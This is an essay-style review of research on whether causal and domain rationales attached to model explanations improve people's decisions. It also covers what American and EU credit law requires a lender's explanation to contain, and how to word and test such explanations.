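A rationale can succeed on one measure without succeeding on others. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's recommendation, the influential inputs and a reason for each. She might like this better than a bare list of inputs (preference). She might get better at predicting what the model will do with other applicants (understanding). She might follow its recommendations more often (reliance). Or she might make better loans, lending to more people who repay and fewer who don't (decision accuracy).

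It is easy to mistake greater reliance for better decisions. Suppose the officer can only approve or refuse, and the model's recommendation is right with probability $p$. She accepts a share $r$ of its right recommendations and a share $w$ of its wrong ones. Since there are only two options, she decides correctly whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, so

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,r+(1-p)(1-w)$$

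If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who accepts 95% of its right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones is right 84% of the time. Rationales that convinced her to accept every recommendation would lower her accuracy to 80%. A colleague who accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones is right 70% of the time. If the same rationales convinced him to accept every recommendation, his accuracy would rise to 80%, even if all the rationales were false.

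*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations of AI systems on people. Explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but results were mixed for trust, usability and tests of what people actually understood. Most of these papers study explanations in general. Much less research tests whether a list of inputs with reasons works better than the list alone.

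### Explanations that people prefer

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) asked 189 people in the United States and Canada to rank explanations of a simulated self-driving car's actions. Each person watched three short clips of the car changing lane or speed, and after each clip ranked seven explanations of the form "The car did this because of that". Three came from older methods, which use rules of thumb to pick out important factors. The other four came from a new method, which represents the car's planning calculation as a causal graph and looks for variables that would have changed the car's action if they had been different.

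People preferred the causal explanations to older ones that used the same type of information. For example, the explanation from an older method was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation also included that the car was two seconds from a collision in that lane and that the right lane was empty.

The second explanation is clearly better, but it also gives three times as many reasons. Nashed and colleagues kept the wording similar by using the same sentence template throughout, but they didn't keep the number of reasons the same. An older method that listed three relevant facts might have done just as well. The type of information also mattered, since the older method that described the traffic ranked above two of the causal explanations, which described the program's rewards and the likely results of its actions.

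"Causal" here refers to causes inside the planning program, so these explanations describe a computational path rather than give a causal rationale. They may feel complete because every driver already knows why being two seconds from a collision is a reason to change lanes. An applicant reading about her savings has no such knowledge. A ranking also doesn't measure whether a passenger would know when to take over from the car.

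Lim, Cahaly and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to a domain rationale with medical students in *Diagrammatization*. They built a neural network that diagnoses heart disease from recordings of heartbeats. Doctors learn to recognise these diseases by the shape of the murmur, the extra sound that blood makes as it flows through a faulty valve. In aortic stenosis, for example, the valve is stiff and the murmur gets louder and then quieter, while in mitral regurgitation the volume stays about the same.

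The network makes a first guess at the diagnosis, finds the murmur in the recording, and works out which phase of the heartbeat it falls in. It then adjusts the typical shape for each disease until it fits the murmur as closely as possible. The remaining gap for disease $y$ is

$$d_y=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(h_y(t)-a(t)\bigr)^2$$

where $a(t)$ is the loudness of the murmur at time $t$, $h_y(t)$ is the fitted shape, and $T$ is the length of the murmur. The network combines these gaps with the phase of the heartbeat and its first guess to reach a final diagnosis. The explanation is a drawing of the best shape over the recording.

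In one case, the shapes for mitral valve prolapse and mitral stenosis both fitted well. But the murmur came while the heart was contracting, and mitral stenosis causes murmurs only while the heart is relaxing, so the diagnosis was prolapse. A cardiologist could give the same argument. The argument is also largely faithful, since the network uses the shapes and the phase to reach its answer, but the drawing leaves out whatever led to the first guess.

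Lim and colleagues compared these drawings with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a recording that most influenced a model. The students found the drawings more clinically sound, useful and convincing, perhaps partly because the drawings were more familiar. One saliency map used a spectrogram, a picture of the pitches in a sound over time, which doctors don't learn to read. A simpler map marked only the important moments, which made the comparison fairer, but it still didn't look like anything from medical training.

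Students have good reason to prefer the drawings, because they can see whether the shape fits the recording and reject the diagnosis if it doesn't. The drawings should therefore also help them judge when to rely on a diagnosis. But Lim and colleagues could recruit only a few students, so they ran a qualitative study and did not test whether the drawings led to more accurate diagnoses.

### A chart of random numbers

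To measure how much an explanation helps, you need to know how well people do with an empty one. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included such a "placebo". They showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate in the real world. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both predicted New York prices, so the New York model was the right choice.

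For each model, participants saw a bar chart of its most important inputs, such as the number of bedrooms or reviews. Some charts showed SHAP scores, and others showed the weights from a simple linear model, either ridge or lasso regression. The placebo charts looked the same but showed random numbers. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a basic one with 19 inputs and an extended one with eight more, many of them categorical.

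| Chart | Correct choices, basic data | Correct choices, extended data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP scores | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the extended data, people who saw SHAP scores chose correctly 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people who saw random numbers. The SHAP scores therefore improved accuracy by about nine percentage points. Comparing them with the 50% expected from guessing would overstate the improvement as about nineteen points. With the basic data, SHAP scores improved accuracy by about three points over random numbers. People who saw ridge weights for the extended data did worse than those who saw random numbers.

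Random numbers can't have helped these participants, so they must have used something else. Each chart came with the model's error on one listing, and Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error. They had been instructed not to, but doing so would have given the right answer for five of the ten pairs in the basic data and six of the ten in the extended data, very close to the participants' 49.5% and 60.2%.

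Every group saw a chart, so this experiment can't show whether a placebo is better or worse than no explanation. Most of the participants were novices, but choosing between two models is a developer's decision. The charts gave no reasons why bedrooms or reviews should affect a price, so people had to judge whether the important inputs made sense. Dinu and colleagues didn't test whether a rationale would have helped them do this.

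### True causal information can make decisions worse

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of causal information on decisions made without a model's prediction. In the first experiment, 1,718 people in the United States gave advice to Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight while still making friends and having time to study. They could suggest a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct.

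A third of the participants saw only the question. Another third also saw a short text about the causes of weight gain, and the rest saw the same information as a causal graph. The control group did best. Later experiments repeated this question and added others about diabetes and retirement savings:

| Question | No causal information | Causal text | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 88.8% | 82.7% | 80.1% |
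| Avoiding weight gain, repeated with new participants | 89.1% | 81.3% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes (people without it) | 69.9% | not tested | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes (people without it), repeated | 66.9% | not tested | 86.6% |
| Reducing the risk of diabetes (people without it) | 68.9% | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Reducing the risk in retirement savings | 70.3% | 58.0% for text and diagram combined | |

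Zheng and colleagues suggest that experience explains these results. Almost everyone has thought about their weight, so new information about it may conflict with what they already believe. People who have never managed diabetes have fewer beliefs about it, so they can accept new information as given.

Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy on both questions, which is mildly reassuring. In the repeat of the weight question, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% without causal information to 69.5% with the diagram. In the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8%.

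The best test of this account would compare people with and without diabetes on the same question. In the second experiment, the diagram seemed to make people with type 2 diabetes slightly less accurate (61.5% without it and 50.0% with it), but the drop was not statistically significant in a group of only 23. The difference between the diagram's effect on them and on everyone else was only marginally significant (p = .09). In the last experiment, their accuracy fell from 100% to 41.7% when they had causal information, a significant drop but one based on only 19 people.

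The benefit for people without diabetes is also less certain than it first appears. It was large and significant both times for the question about managing diabetes. For the question about reducing the risk, the improvement with the diagram was smaller and not significant (p = .28), and people who saw the text did no better than the control group.

Another possible explanation for the difference between the weight and diabetes questions is that the researchers deliberately made the diagram about managing diabetes simpler than the one about weight. They asked participants to advise Bob, who usually met his friends for hamburgers on Fridays. The right answer, to order a grilled chicken salad and suggest a bike ride, was the only option that acted on two of the causes. This would have been easy to see in a simple diagram that contained both diet and exercise.

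Jane's diagram contained several causes, which made more than one answer look attractive. The share of people who recommended the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5% with either kind of causal information. The share who told her to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4% with the diagram, in which friends affected weight indirectly. These people may have understood the diagram. It gave them true reasons to recommend other answers but didn't help them see that one short walk a week would have little effect.

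### Showing only the part that matters

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023), who also worked on the earlier experiments, tested whether the extra causes were the problem. They began with a large causal graph of body weight, simplified from a UK government map with over 100 variables. Some participants saw the whole graph with each question, others saw only the part that led to the right answer, and a control group saw no diagram. They then did the same for 12 other topics, such as saving money, buying a house and giving to charity. In further experiments, they highlighted the relevant part of the full graph in orange, or added two extra variables to the small graph.

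| Topics (participants) | No diagram | Full graph | Relevant part only | Relevant part highlighted | Relevant part plus two variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (263) | 68.3% | 68.1% | 84.1% | – | – |
| Weight (253) | 65.4% | 61.5% | – | 75.7% | – |
| 12 topics (300) | 59.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | – | – |
| 12 topics (300) | 65.8% | 65.1% | – | 81.1% | – |
| 12 topics (400) | 54.0% | 58.6% | 74.6% | – | 63.3% |

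In every experiment, people with the full graph did about as well as people with no diagram. Showing only the relevant part improved accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points over no diagram. These were familiar topics, so experience doesn't prevent people from using causal information. Highlighting worked about as well, although its advantage over no diagram was not quite statistically significant for the weight questions (p = .08).

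The last column is the most surprising, because Kleinberg and Marsh chose extra variables that should have helped people rule out a wrong answer. For example, one diagram about charity gained an arrow showing that public recognition encourages donations, and one of the wrong answers was to make all donations anonymous. But the two additions removed most of the benefit, and people did not do significantly better than with the full graph or no diagram.

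The researchers knew the right answer before they drew each diagram, and they included only the path that led to it, so each diagram was close to a hint. The results show that people will use such a hint, but not that explanations should give one short causal path, because a bank explaining a prediction doesn't know in advance whether the prediction is right.

A small diagram strongly affected people's answers to one question. Daniel wanted to lose weight, and participants could tell him to add vegetables to his recipes or to fast-forward through food adverts. The diagram showed a chain from food adverts to diet to weight. Without a diagram, 96% chose adding vegetables and 1% chose skipping the adverts. With the small diagram, 55% chose adding vegetables and 44% chose skipping the adverts. With the full graph, the figures were 85% and 12%.

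Kleinberg and Marsh don't count either answer as correct, because in the full graph an early cause can affect weight by several routes. But in a single chain of uncertain links, acting on the cause nearer the outcome is more likely to work. If each link works 90% of the time, changing the diet works 90% of the time, while cutting out the adverts works only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. So the small diagram moved many people towards cutting out the adverts, the action less likely to work in the chain it showed.

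A small diagram supporting a wrong recommendation might steer people just as well, although Kleinberg and Marsh didn't test one. In the earlier experiment with a credit model trained on reversed answers, domain arguments did not appear to help people notice that the model was wrong. A selective causal path could have the same weakness, because whoever selects it leaves out the causes that would count against the recommendation.

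### Wanting information and using it

In a final experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh let 800 people choose how much information they wanted before each of the 12 questions:

| Choice | Share of choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 21% | 64.6% |
| Just the basics | 42% | 80.2% |
| The basics plus a little extra | 23% | 77.0% |
| All the information | 14% | 69.7% |

The most popular choice was also the most useful, so people's preferences were not bad overall. But those who turned down the diagram were the least accurate and, on average, the most confident. Across all participants, greater confidence went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.15). Because people chose their own diagrams, some of these differences may come from the people rather than the information; for example, someone who asks for the full graph may already be unsure about the topic.

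Among people who chose just the basics, those with a graduate degree were right 65% of the time, unexpectedly less often than those with only a bachelor's degree (79%) or no education beyond high school (78%). Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may distrust a simple diagram because they think it leaves out important factors. If so, a bank's specialists might benefit less from a simple rationale than its customers do.

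*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence on prior knowledge. In the study, 337 people answered four questions about health and savings and wrote down how they had reached their answers. Each person saw some questions with causal information and some without. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram, which repeats the earlier finding.

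People who had no causal information relied more on their prior knowledge and experience. Their answers were more often right when they mentioned that knowledge or experience, or considered how practical each option was. Among people who saw a diagram, none of this reasoning predicted a right answer. True information could plausibly do harm, then, by drawing people away from reasoning that was working well.

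The researchers also asked people how the information compared with what they already believed. With the causal texts, people who reported a partial match were less likely to be right, while those who reported no match were more likely to be right. With the diagrams, people did better when they said they had relied only on the information provided. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that people struggle to reconcile two accounts that only partly agree, and find it easier to follow just one.

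This part of the study was exploratory. One researcher coded the answers, and nobody checked whether people's prior beliefs were true. The highlighting experiment is better evidence about the cause of the problem because it assigned people to groups at random. Everyone who saw the full graph had to reconcile the same amount of information with their beliefs, but people did much better when the relevant part was highlighted in orange. Not knowing where to look therefore seems to matter more than conflict with prior beliefs, though that conflict may still play a role.

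Samantha Kleinberg co-wrote all three papers, so the findings still need independent replication. The accuracy figures also depend on which answers the researchers chose as correct. One participant chose a walk, reasoning that exercise is easier to keep up every day than a healthy diet. The researchers counted this answer as wrong, but a busy student might benefit more from advice she would follow. Every decision in these experiments was hypothetical, so none affected the participants' weight or finances.

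### Is it the reason or the emphasis?

Besides giving a reason, a rationale makes the explanation longer, repeats the name of an input, and draws attention to some inputs over others. None of these studies isolates the effect of the reason, which would require comparing two explanations of the same length that emphasise the same inputs, with only one explaining why those inputs matter.

Several of these studies isolate a different factor. Dinu and colleagues separated the numbers in an attribution from the appearance of the chart. Zheng and colleagues presented the same causal information as text and as a diagram, and found no significant difference between the two for the weight question. In the highlighting experiment, Kleinberg and Marsh kept the causal information the same and changed only the emphasis, which raised accuracy on the 12 topics by 16 percentage points. It also gives a rough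 test of causal information without emphasis. One group saw the full graph in plain black and another saw nothing, and their accuracy was almost identical.

On this evidence, emphasis on the relevant factors seems to explain most of the effect. But Kleinberg and Marsh had no group that saw those factors without arrows. If Daniel's question had come with a note that listed only "food adverts, diet", people might have chosen the adverts just as often. The experiments on domain rationales also didn't isolate the effect of the rationales, because the encyclopaedia sentences about company shares and the actuary's texts about car insurance both came with other additions.

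The clearest evidence that people can use the causal content itself comes from questions about imaginary worlds. Kleinberg and Marsh asked participants how to make an alien called Urv dance faster. A diagram showed that another alien, Durk, was slowing him down, so the correct answer was to remove Durk from the dance. Participants had no prior knowledge of these aliens, and the question contained no other clues to the answer. People who saw only the relevant part of the diagram got 81.4% of such questions right, and those who saw the full diagram got 62.6%. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%.

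An applicant who can't imagine what her address has to do with repaying a loan is in a similar position. She has few beliefs for a causal rationale to conflict with, and no good way to work out the connection herself, so rationales should be most likely to improve decisions for inputs like this one. But participants only had to read the alien diagrams, which were true by definition, while the applicant would also have to decide whether to believe the bank.

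## What does the law require the explanation to say?

Neither American nor European law clearly requires a lender to give the applicant a rationale, so she may never receive one. American credit law requires lenders to name the inputs that counted most against her. European law also gives her a right to learn about the procedure. Some legal scholars want companies to justify their inputs as well, but this is still only a proposal.

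### "Length of residence" is enough

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in American lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving it. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell her she has 60 days to ask for them. Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, points out that citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

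The duty to give reasons dates from 1976. According to a Senate report from that year, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, the duty was meant to make lenders less likely to discriminate and to tell rejected applicants what was wrong with their credit status. The report's examples of useful reasons included a short residence in the area and a recent change of job.

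The official commentary on Regulation B requires less than those examples suggest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A letter can give "length of residence" as a reason, for instance, without adding that the residence was too short.

An applicant can learn very little from a stated reason such as "length of residence". In the credit scoring system that Taylor described, someone with two years at her address scored lower than people who had just moved in. If her letter gave that reason, she would probably assume that she should have stayed longer, when she could have scored higher by moving house the month before.

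But the commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice must include "age of automobile", even if she can't see what that has to do with her creditworthiness. Regulation B therefore requires the lender to name these inputs, but not to describe the procedure or justify their use.

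### Choosing the principal reasons

Lenders have some freedom in how they pick the principal reasons. The commentary gives two methods for systems that award points for each factor. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. In this invented example, the two methods rank the factors differently:

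| | Savings | Time at address |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average among people who just passed | 18 | 30 |
| Shortfall against people who just passed | 8 | 10 |
| Average among all applicants | 30 | 32 |
| Shortfall against all applicants | 20 | 12 |

With only two factors, the lender would name both. But according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so if there were dozens of factors, the choice of method could determine which ones she reads about.

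In a system that just adds up points, a factor's interventional Shapley value is the applicant's points for that factor minus the average for all applicants. This is the shortfall with the sign reversed, so a lender could defend using Shapley values to choose its reasons. A more complex model has no separate points to compare, so the lender would have to argue that its method gives substantially similar results.

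Some of the other attribution methods could break the rule. With conditioning, the principal reasons could include an input that the model never used. Causal SHAP could leave out an input that the model used, such as the age of the car, because that input has no causal effect on repayment.

### Guidance on complex models

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models, and neither is still in force. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022), dealt with models that the lenders themselves may not fully understand. According to Mondaq, the Bureau concluded that these lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. In the second circular, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders could not pick from the checklist on its sample forms when none of the listed reasons was accurate.

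A lender can't give a rationale for an input in place of the input itself. In an example from the second circular, a model rejected someone because of their profession. A lender that gave "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule, even if it believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the Bureau held that even lawful guidance should return only if it was necessary to reduce compliance burdens. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary. Neither makes an exception for complex models, so a lender that uses a neural network must still name the factors the network actually scored.

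Accuracy can also favour the reason that sounds more like a rationale. In the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026), for example, a bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with good credit and a stable job because it doubted that the applicant's income would continue. The journal advised against writing "insufficient income", since the current income was sufficient, or "immigration status", if that was not the actual reason. It suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

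That explanation was accurate because the bank had based its decision on whether the income would last. If a scoring model had deducted points for immigration status, and this had been a principal reason for the refusal, the bank would have had to say so. Whether a statement about future income is accurate therefore depends on how the lender made its decision.

The Bureau changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but none of the three changes listed in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, concerns the content of notices. The most relevant one removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. A lender could defend such a practice by showing a legitimate business need for it. That defense was probably the closest American credit law came to making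 lenders justify an input, although they would have justified it to a court or regulator rather than in the applicant's letter.

The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Advocacy groups are challenging it in court, as National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* reports, but the court did not suspend it. The underlying concern remains, and PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

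### A right to the procedure

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was wrong, since it showed that she had very good credit despite the refusal.

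An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To check all this, she should also get a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year. The CJEU, however, held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data it used. The CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

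The GDPR therefore requires the explanation to give the procedure and the personal data that went into it. The "principles" in the judgment are those the company applied in using the data, so "we give income twice the weight of savings" fits the term better than a justification such as "savings help people through emergencies".

The purpose of the right gives some support to a wider reading. The CJEU reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. If CK wanted to argue that her address was irrelevant to whether she would pay her phone bill, it would help to know why the company thought it was relevant. A counterfactual explanation would not tell her that, yet the CJEU was prepared to accept one.

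### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates another right to an explanation, for people affected by decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The organisation using the system must clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This explanation again concerns the procedure. The "main elements" would probably include the most important inputs, but the article doesn't explicitly require the organisation to justify them.

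Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who considers a model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and other uses on the Act's list. An applicant could argue that she can already use the right because the list exists. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

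The same law has a transitional rule for high-risk systems already in use when the classification rules start to apply. The Act covers the operators of these systems only if the design changes significantly after that date. A bank that kept an old credit model might therefore avoid Article 86 for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### What a short list of reasons takes for granted

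In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue that counterfactual explanations and principal reasons both pick out only a few inputs, and that their usefulness depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

One assumption is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. The loan applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, but then lose points for having a new employer. Another assumption is that the data alone can show how to compare inputs. A bank might compare £900 of savings with £14,000 of income based on how much each varies among past applicants, but that wouldn't show which is harder for her to get.

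The explanations also assume that an input matters only to the decision in question. The applicant could save £900 by cancelling her home insurance, which might get her the loan but would be a bad idea. And they assume the model will stay the same. If the bank updates it while she is saving, £1,200 may no longer be enough.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see a paradox here. To give advice that respected the applicant's own priorities, the bank would have to learn much more about her life, which would be intrusive. Without that information, the bank keeps considerable power over what she does next, because it chooses which inputs to mention.

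A causal rationale would solve only part of this. She could use it to anticipate the effect of changing jobs, as in Karimi and colleagues' method for finding effective actions. But it would not show how much she values her insurance, or stop the bank from changing its model. These are good reasons not to treat a list of inputs as advice, but they don't show that lenders should have to explain why each input matters.

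### A duty to justify

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue for such a duty in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). They think European data protection law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. Their proposed right would cover inferences that both invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. A prediction that an applicant won't repay a loan could qualify, since she can't disprove it at the time.

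Before using such an inference, the company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

The duty would require much more than naming the inputs or describing the procedure. A bank might prove that people who buy certain shoes repay less often, and still fail to show that shoe purchases are an acceptable basis for refusing credit. But the duty would not always require a causal rationale. The bank could defend its use of past missed payments by pointing to their obvious relevance and a reliable statistical pattern, without knowing why people had missed them.

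### The case for asking less

One objection to a duty to justify is its cost. Someone would have to write a reason for every input, as for the job centre model, and also find evidence for each reason. If an update reversed an input's effect, the company would have to revise the explanation. A large bank could probably manage this, but a small lender might struggle.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The secret is usually in the formula and its weights, and a competitor would gain nothing from reading that savings can pay for car repairs. The secret might sometimes be that an unusual input predicts repayment,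 but an American lender would already have to name that input if it was a principal reason for a refusal.

The risk of invented reasons is more serious. CK had trouble verifying even a description of what the company's program had done. A court could check such a description against the program and its records, but to check a causal rationale it would need evidence about borrowers. Under the present American rule, a lender that knows only that people with older cars miss more payments can honestly write "age of automobile". If the lender also had to explain why they miss more payments, it would be under pressure to invent a reason, and a language model could supply a convincing one in seconds.

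Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal reduces this risk by requiring a company to justify an inference before using it. The company couldn't make up a reason to fit a particular refusal, and a regulator would have time to ask for evidence. The regulator could also let companies admit that they have found a reliable correlation but don't know its cause. The regulator would then have to decide whether the correlation was enough to refuse someone a loan.

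## How should an explanation with a rationale be written and tested?

If the bank tells applicants why its inputs matter, whether or not the law requires it, its letters will contain claims about the model and claims about borrowers. These need different evidence, and the bank also has to find out whether readers can tell the two kinds of claims apart.

### Inputs that people can reason about

A rationale is useful only if readers understand the input it explains. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 social workers and supervisors who screen child abuse reports in a Colorado county. A linear model with 461 inputs predicted how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home within two years and converted this likelihood into a risk score from 1 to 20. The researchers built a tool that showed how much each input raised or lowered the score, and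 13 screeners tried it on past reports combined with artificial data.

The screeners found these attributions helpful in 91.8% of their 73 case analyses, but the inputs caused a lot of confusion. There were far too many inputs, so the final tool shows ten unless the user asks for more. Statements such as "child has siblings: false" were hard to read, so the tool now shows "child does not have siblings". The model also used both the child's age and a separate yes-or-no input for each age group, so an age group could get a high score while age did not. The researchers merged these inputs and added their scores.

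In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) use this and four other projects to define what people need from an input. A readable input uses words or codes that its readers know. A human-worded one uses the phrasing they would naturally choose. An understandable one refers to something real that they can reason about, and a meaningful one is something they have reason to believe is related to the outcome. Developers often make inputs worse in these respects when they prepare data for a model, so the researchers recommend converting them back for the explanation:

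| What the model receives | What the reader could see |
|---|---|
| "Gender is female: true" | "Gender: female" |
| Separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals | The total number of referrals |
| An elevation between 2,525 and 3,192 metres | A natural zone, such as foothills or alpine |
| A patient's average pulse | The pulse recording itself |

The bank might need to convert the applicant's savings back to pounds, because models often receive amounts as a number of standard deviations from the average. If average savings are £2,100 and the standard deviation is £2,000, an input of −0.9 means she has £2,100 − 0.9 × £2,000 = £300. The letter should give the £300. Her attribution of −13 stays the same. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that does such conversions automatically.

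Merging inputs is riskier than rewording them. Adding their scores works for a linear model like the one in Colorado, but in other models the Shapley value of a group can differ from the sum of its members' values. A total can also hide opposing effects. If one kind of referral raised a child's score by 3 and another lowered it by 2, the reader would see only an increase of 1.

Rewording also can't make an input meaningful. One screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk score and commented, "which I can't imagine is protective". The tool's labels probably added to the confusion. The researchers had called inputs "risk factors" and "protective factors" to match the screeners' own language, but to a social worker, a protective factor might be a trusted adult in the child's life. Here, it meant only that the missing dates had lowered the score. The label "lowered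 the score" would have been less familiar but more accurate.

### Separating the two claims

The sentence about the model should give the input's value, the direction it moved the prediction, and the baseline for the comparison. It should use scores computed by intervening on the model's inputs, not by conditioning on them.

The rationale should then have its own sentence that gives its source and indicates how strong the evidence is. The verb can convey much of this. "Savings help people repay" requires a trial or a careful study that rules out common causes of saving and repayment, such as steady work. "People with savings repay more often" requires only the bank's records. "Underwriters look for savings" requires evidence about underwriters and implies nothing about what causes missed payments.

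When nobody knows the reason, the writer should say so in the explanation. For the missing dates of birth, the tool could display "This lowered the score. We do not know why the model learned this." The reason may be that the county has fewer details about families it has had little contact with. An analyst could check whether missing dates are more common among families without earlier referrals, but this guess doesn't belong in the explanation until someone has done so.

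### Four versions of one reason

Here are four ways to tell the applicant about her savings. The third and fourth versions each add a rationale to the second.

| Version | What the bank writes | Evidence for the added words |
|---|---|---|
| Input only | "Main reason: savings." | Attributions in which savings lowered her prediction the most |
| With the model's direction | "Your savings of £300 lowered your predicted chance of repaying. With savings of £1,200, the prediction would have reached our cut-off of 80%." | Her application, and reruns of the model with different savings |
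| With a causal rationale | "Savings can help people keep up their payments after an unexpected bill. Borrowers often give such bills as the reason for a missed payment, but we have not tested whether saving more improves repayment." | Interviews or records of why borrowers missed payments; a trial before the bank claims anything stronger |
| With a domain rationale | "Underwriters usually want borrowers to have three monthly payments in reserve, which is £1,200 on this loan. This is a custom of the trade." | A lending manual or a survey of underwriters |

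The fourth version could mislead the applicant. Because £1,200 appears in both the model's sentence and the underwriters' rule, the applicant will probably conclude that the model follows the rule. The bank can test this by rerunning the model with an income of £30,000. If the penalty for low savings then stops at £1,500, the model's threshold is 5% of income, and the letter should make clear that the model did not apply the underwriters' rule.

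The third version is less persuasive than it could be, because half of it is about what the bank hasn't tested. The bank will be tempted to cut that half, but then the applicant couldn't know that the reason is only a reasonable guess about borrowers.

### Guidance from the UK regulator

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and its national institute for data science and AI, The Alan Turing Institute, produced *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance for organisations that have to write such letters. The most relevant part, *Task 4*, covers turning a system's results into reasons that people can understand. It treats a model's output as a set of correlations, which staff can't present as causes based on the statistics alone. It tells staff to use their knowledge of the field and the person's circumstances to check whether each correlation makes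 sense in the case, and then explain how they used it in the decision.

In one of the ICO's examples, a patient who doesn't smoke but has a family history of lung cancer has a high predicted risk of the disease. The doctor treats family history as a strong factor because she knows that relatives share genes and surroundings. She has checked this causal rationale against the patient's circumstances. In another example, a model rejects a job candidate because long periods of unemployment correlate with poor work performance. The candidate had spent those years caring for family full-time, so the reviewer should question whether the correlation applies.

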